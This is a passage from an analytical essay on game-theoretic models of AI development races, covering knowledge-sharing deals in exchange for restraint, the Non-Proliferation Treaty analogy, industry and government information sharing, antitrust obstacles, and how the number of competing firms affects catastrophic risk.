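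Following this advice requires knowing how decisive the race is. The model assumes that everyone knows this value, m, and that it stays fixed, and the paper lists both assumptions as limitations. It suggests judging m by how confidently the participants talk. In the race for the atomic bomb, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take.

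For AI, the same test gives a different result now than in 2023, when the article came out. At the time, the article warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed slowing development. Fast progress is the sign that Emery-Xu and colleagues propose to look for, though it doesn't prove that a small lead would settle the race.

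If decisiveness rises over time, openness also has a delayed drawback. Rivals remember what they learned early, so early disclosure can leave them well informed when the race reaches its most decisive stage.

Another limit is that the model fixes what each side knows, while real states can bluff, spy or choose what to reveal. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, and Khrushchev's boast was an attempt to manipulate beliefs. The model also leaves out the decision whether to enter the race. Most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and if a laggard could leave the race, revealing a large gap would probably help more than the formulas imply.

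When rivals can respond to each other over time, information also lets each check that the other is holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that as detection gets faster, it can first hurt and then help. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium. If the delay falls to one unit, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it falls to half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

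In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. In the earlier example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. With a hazard of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3, the firms can then sustain restraint only if a secret racer would be caught before its lead reached about 0.1, enough to raise its profits by roughly a fifth. The paper's remedy is for firms to commit to revealing their internal progress before they deploy it, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research from inside the company. If the hazard is too low, however, openness cannot sustain restraint, because each firm would rather race even if its rival found out at once.

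## Sharing in return for restraint, and what AI rivals share in practice

A leader can also share knowledge in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a deal in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries with a lagging state for as long as the lagging state does no research of its own.

### The bargain, step by step

Two states can do research on AI. The gap between them is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that ends the race. Each period has four steps:

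1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states.
3. If a discovery turns out to be TAI, the race ends. The winner then collects a benefit in every later period, and the loser pays a cost.
4. Otherwise, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its lead to hand over.

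The states also benefit from discoveries short of TAI. They split the benefit of each discovery they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of any that only it has. Technology from the leader causes no new failures, because the leader has already tested it.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery short of TAI, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and the states go back to competing. The leader gains because it is sure to reach TAI first, and the laggard gains because it gets new technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, since only one of them is experimenting.

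### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In one of the paper's examples, doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being TAI, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research causes failures that lower both states' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average. A payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now.

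Stafford and Trager find that the deal holds only if the gap is 2. The figures below, derived from their rules, show why. A positive number means the state does better by keeping the deal than by starting a race.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
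| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard would rather race. At a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win anyway that peace isn't worth sharing a discovery for, since sharing lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 in present value. The deal works only at a gap in between, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of 2, it cuts the expected number of failures by almost half, while TAI takes about 25 periods to arrive instead of 24.

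This works only if the stakes are high and transformative AI (TAI) is fairly distant. If the loser's penalty is 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader always refuses because losing is no longer bad enough to make the deal worthwhile. If each discovery had a 30% chance of being TAI, the laggard would accept only at a gap of 5 or more and the leader only at 3 or less, so no deal would be possible.

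Whether a race occurs also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts a deal or gives up without one. If it is very high, no gap prevents a race.

The model is a limited guide to safety because it treats failures as damaging but survivable and assumes that TAI itself carries no risk of disaster. The deal therefore makes the development of TAI safer but not TAI itself. The model also leaves out investment in safety, though Stafford and Trager expect a deal to ease the pressure to cut corners.

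Keeping the laggard out also makes sense only if its research is dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced system creates a hazard, so restraint means that the leader holds back while the laggard races to catch up.

### Why paying the laggard can fail

The leader could offer money instead of technology. A single payment doesn't work without someone to enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

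Regular payments have a different problem. The leader keeps making discoveries that the laggard doesn't get, so the gap grows. If the laggard would eventually fall too far behind to bother racing, the leader could then stop paying without consequence. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader, expecting the race, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal never starts. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the gap fixed, so the laggard's threat to race stays credible.

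Payments can work if discoveries are rare, because they can then last long enough to satisfy the laggard. Stafford and Trager even find cases in which only payment works. Sharing technology works better when discoveries are frequent but TAI is far away. Its drawback is that the laggard can still race if something unexpected breaks the deal, whereas payments leave it further behind.

### When the rivals can't check on each other

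In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret. It can't openly use what it finds, and any failure it causes reveals the cheating. In some cases the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal. But if TAI is far away, or failures are likely or very harmful, the deal can hold even though the leader can't inspect the laggard. For some parameter values, the laggard would keep the deal even if nobody could catch it cheating, just to save the cost of research.

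In the other version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can work, but it can end if the leader makes no discoveries for so long that it runs out of things to share, because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

In each version, only one side's behaviour is hidden. Real rivals may each be unable to see what the other is doing, and Stafford and Trager accept that actual agreements will often need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

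### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's real-world case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between countries that had them and countries that didn't. Some of these states were capable of building weapons within a decade, according to a 1958 US intelligence estimate. The negotiators added a duty to share civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these states were close enough to the bomb to be worth a concession but far enough away to accept one.

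The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning over states without nuclear weapons, whatever Washington intended. Swango's account supports their reply, since it describes American allies and non-aligned states refusing to join without something in return.

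A more serious objection is that civilian aid spreads the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite several studies suggesting that states receiving such aid are more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. One, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Most major suppliers made their aid conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

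These findings are compatible, because the promise in the treaty may restrain states while the aid makes them more capable of breaking it. The model understates this danger because its leader keeps moving ahead and the laggard never gets closer to winning. The requirements for building a nuclear bomb were fixed, so useful aid could bring a state closer to meeting them. By 2004, according to a UN report, at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. An AI deal would carry the same danger if a laggard could do great harm without first overtaking the leader.

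The case also can't isolate the effect of sharing technology, because some states had security guarantees too, which gave them another reason to do without nuclear weapons.

### What rivals can safely share

Safety techniques give the leader little leverage in such a deal. If a technique makes the laggard less likely to cause a disaster, withholding it would also hurt the leader, so the threat to withhold it is weak. A technique that also makes AI more capable would give the leader more leverage, but sharing it would be more dangerous.

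Many techniques improve both safety and performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Trager, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The paper compares four areas of safety research by the risks of working on them with a rival. Joint work might advance the rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

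They judge verification mechanisms (ways to check what others are doing with AI) and protocols particularly suitable for cooperation. They are more wary of tests for whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because these can reveal national security secrets. They assess the risks of cooperation but leave its specific benefits to later work, so they don't rank which areas would reduce danger most.

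The race models give another reason to favour verification. A better way to check on a rival doesn't make a powerful system safer to deploy, so it gives developers little reason to take more risk. It also helps with the monitoring that deals need. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

### What developers and governments share now

AI developers already share some safety information. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated their models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the evaluation as focused on publicly released models. Exercises like this reveal weaknesses, but little about how far ahead a rival's unreleased systems are.

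A more regular exchange takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards
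- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help develop biological weapons

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. The full agreement isn't public, according to a forum comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

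In the race models' terms, members exchange safety techniques and some news about capabilities. The published descriptions don't mention any restraint in return. Sharing defences against jailbreaks could lead to risk compensation. Sharing warnings about a particular attack is less likely to do so, because the warnings mainly help a developer fix what it has already released.

Developers also share with governments. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Through these examinations, the government learns about a developer's capabilities, but the developer's rivals may not. In August, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)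 that the White House had kept its own framework for vetting models secret from everyone except a select group of companies.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

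*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In the paper's illustrative scenario, racing labs use 5% of their computing power for safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every lab use 25% lowers the risk to 54%, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4%. These figures depend on the scenario's pessimistic assumptions, but they show that much of the danger can remain when rivals agree on safety work and keep racing.

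Bucknall and colleagues report continuing cooperation between the United States and China on AI development. They also point to high-level calls for cooperation on safety, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Neither is the kind of deal Stafford and Trager model, in which each transfer depends on the other side's restraint.

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law makes it harder for American companies to agree on restraint than on sharing. Felstead explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Joint safety research would probably be found legal, but companies may avoid it because they aren't sure it would be. US regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer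 protections for sharing information.

An agreement to pause development is riskier because it could count as a restriction on output. Felstead has the same worry about a clause in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. The laggard leaves the race, as in *The IAEA Solution*, but here it gives help instead of receiving it. Felstead notes that the clause is too vague to tell when it would apply.

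One existing law protects joint research from being automatically ruled an antitrust violation, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to temporary, reviewable pauses triggered by specific dangers. Another proposal would copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. That would make it easier to share safety information but wouldn't by itself allow a pause, so companies might share information without agreeing to restraint in return.

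### Are AI developers holding back?

A shared safety technique may persuade rivals to deploy systems they had been holding back, so its effect depends partly on whether they are holding any back. Some public evidence suggests that AI developers find it hard to hold back. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until May 2024, said on resigning that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead recounts. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause scaling its models or delay new ones when safety measures lagged behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it wouldn't help for Anthropic to hold back if rivals kept advancing.

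Kaplan's reason fits the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which close rivals hold back only while each trusts the other to do the same. If other developers think the same way, they may already be deploying the most capable systems they can, and a shared safety technique would then be more likely to lower the risk. But a company that drops a promise to pause may still hold back in some cases. Restraint would be clearer if a developer had kept a finished model off the market because it failed safety tests. A better technique might then lead the developer to release it. Even so, the developer might have held back because it feared lawsuits or unhappy customers rather than because it trusted its rivals.

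A developer can also hold back a model's release while it trains a stronger one, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research. The delay is real restraint if most of the danger comes from deployment, but if most of it comes from development, the developer may still be racing as hard as before.

Developers may also differ in how careful they are. Another safety researcher who left OpenAI, whom Felstead also quotes, warned that even if one lab wants to act responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up. If some developers are careless enough to be at the performance boundary already, sharing with them should be fairly safe. But a careless developer may know how to make its systems safer and choose to spend its effort elsewhere, so another technique may achieve little.

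The GovAI models mostly involve two rivals. In a field with both careful and careless developers, publishing a safety technique could make the careless ones safer but give the careful ones a reason to release more.

### A race with many firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of competing firms affects the risk of "doom". In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk but slows the firm down. Spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share that goes to speed, and the risk rises.

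When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. In the GovAI models, too, each side races because the other does. In *The IAEA Solution*, however, a competitor that is far behind can drop out, because its chance of winning becomes too small to justify the cost of research.

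The models disagree more about adding competitors. In the three-player race of Stafford and colleagues, a second leader can lower the risk, so the risk can depend on the gaps between rivals as well as their number. Merging firms could lower the risk in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but it might also create a dominant leader with desperate rivals.

The models also disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow only part of the way, and under some prize structures one lab's restraint may not encourage restraint in others. The theory doesn't settle which result is closer to the truth, and a developer would need to know that when deciding whether to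 slow down first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk only when there are few firms. Above the critical number of firms, it raises the risk. A shared safety technique is like extra resources in that a firm can reach its old level of safety with resources to spare. Unlike extra resources, it also reduces what a firm needs for safety relative to speed, so it should be less likely to raise the risk. Even so, the result suggests that sharing is safer among a few developers than among many.

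Sharing might also make rivals' systems more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. It also finds that firms can wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. A developer that expects to receive its rivals' safety findings has another reason to let them deploy first.
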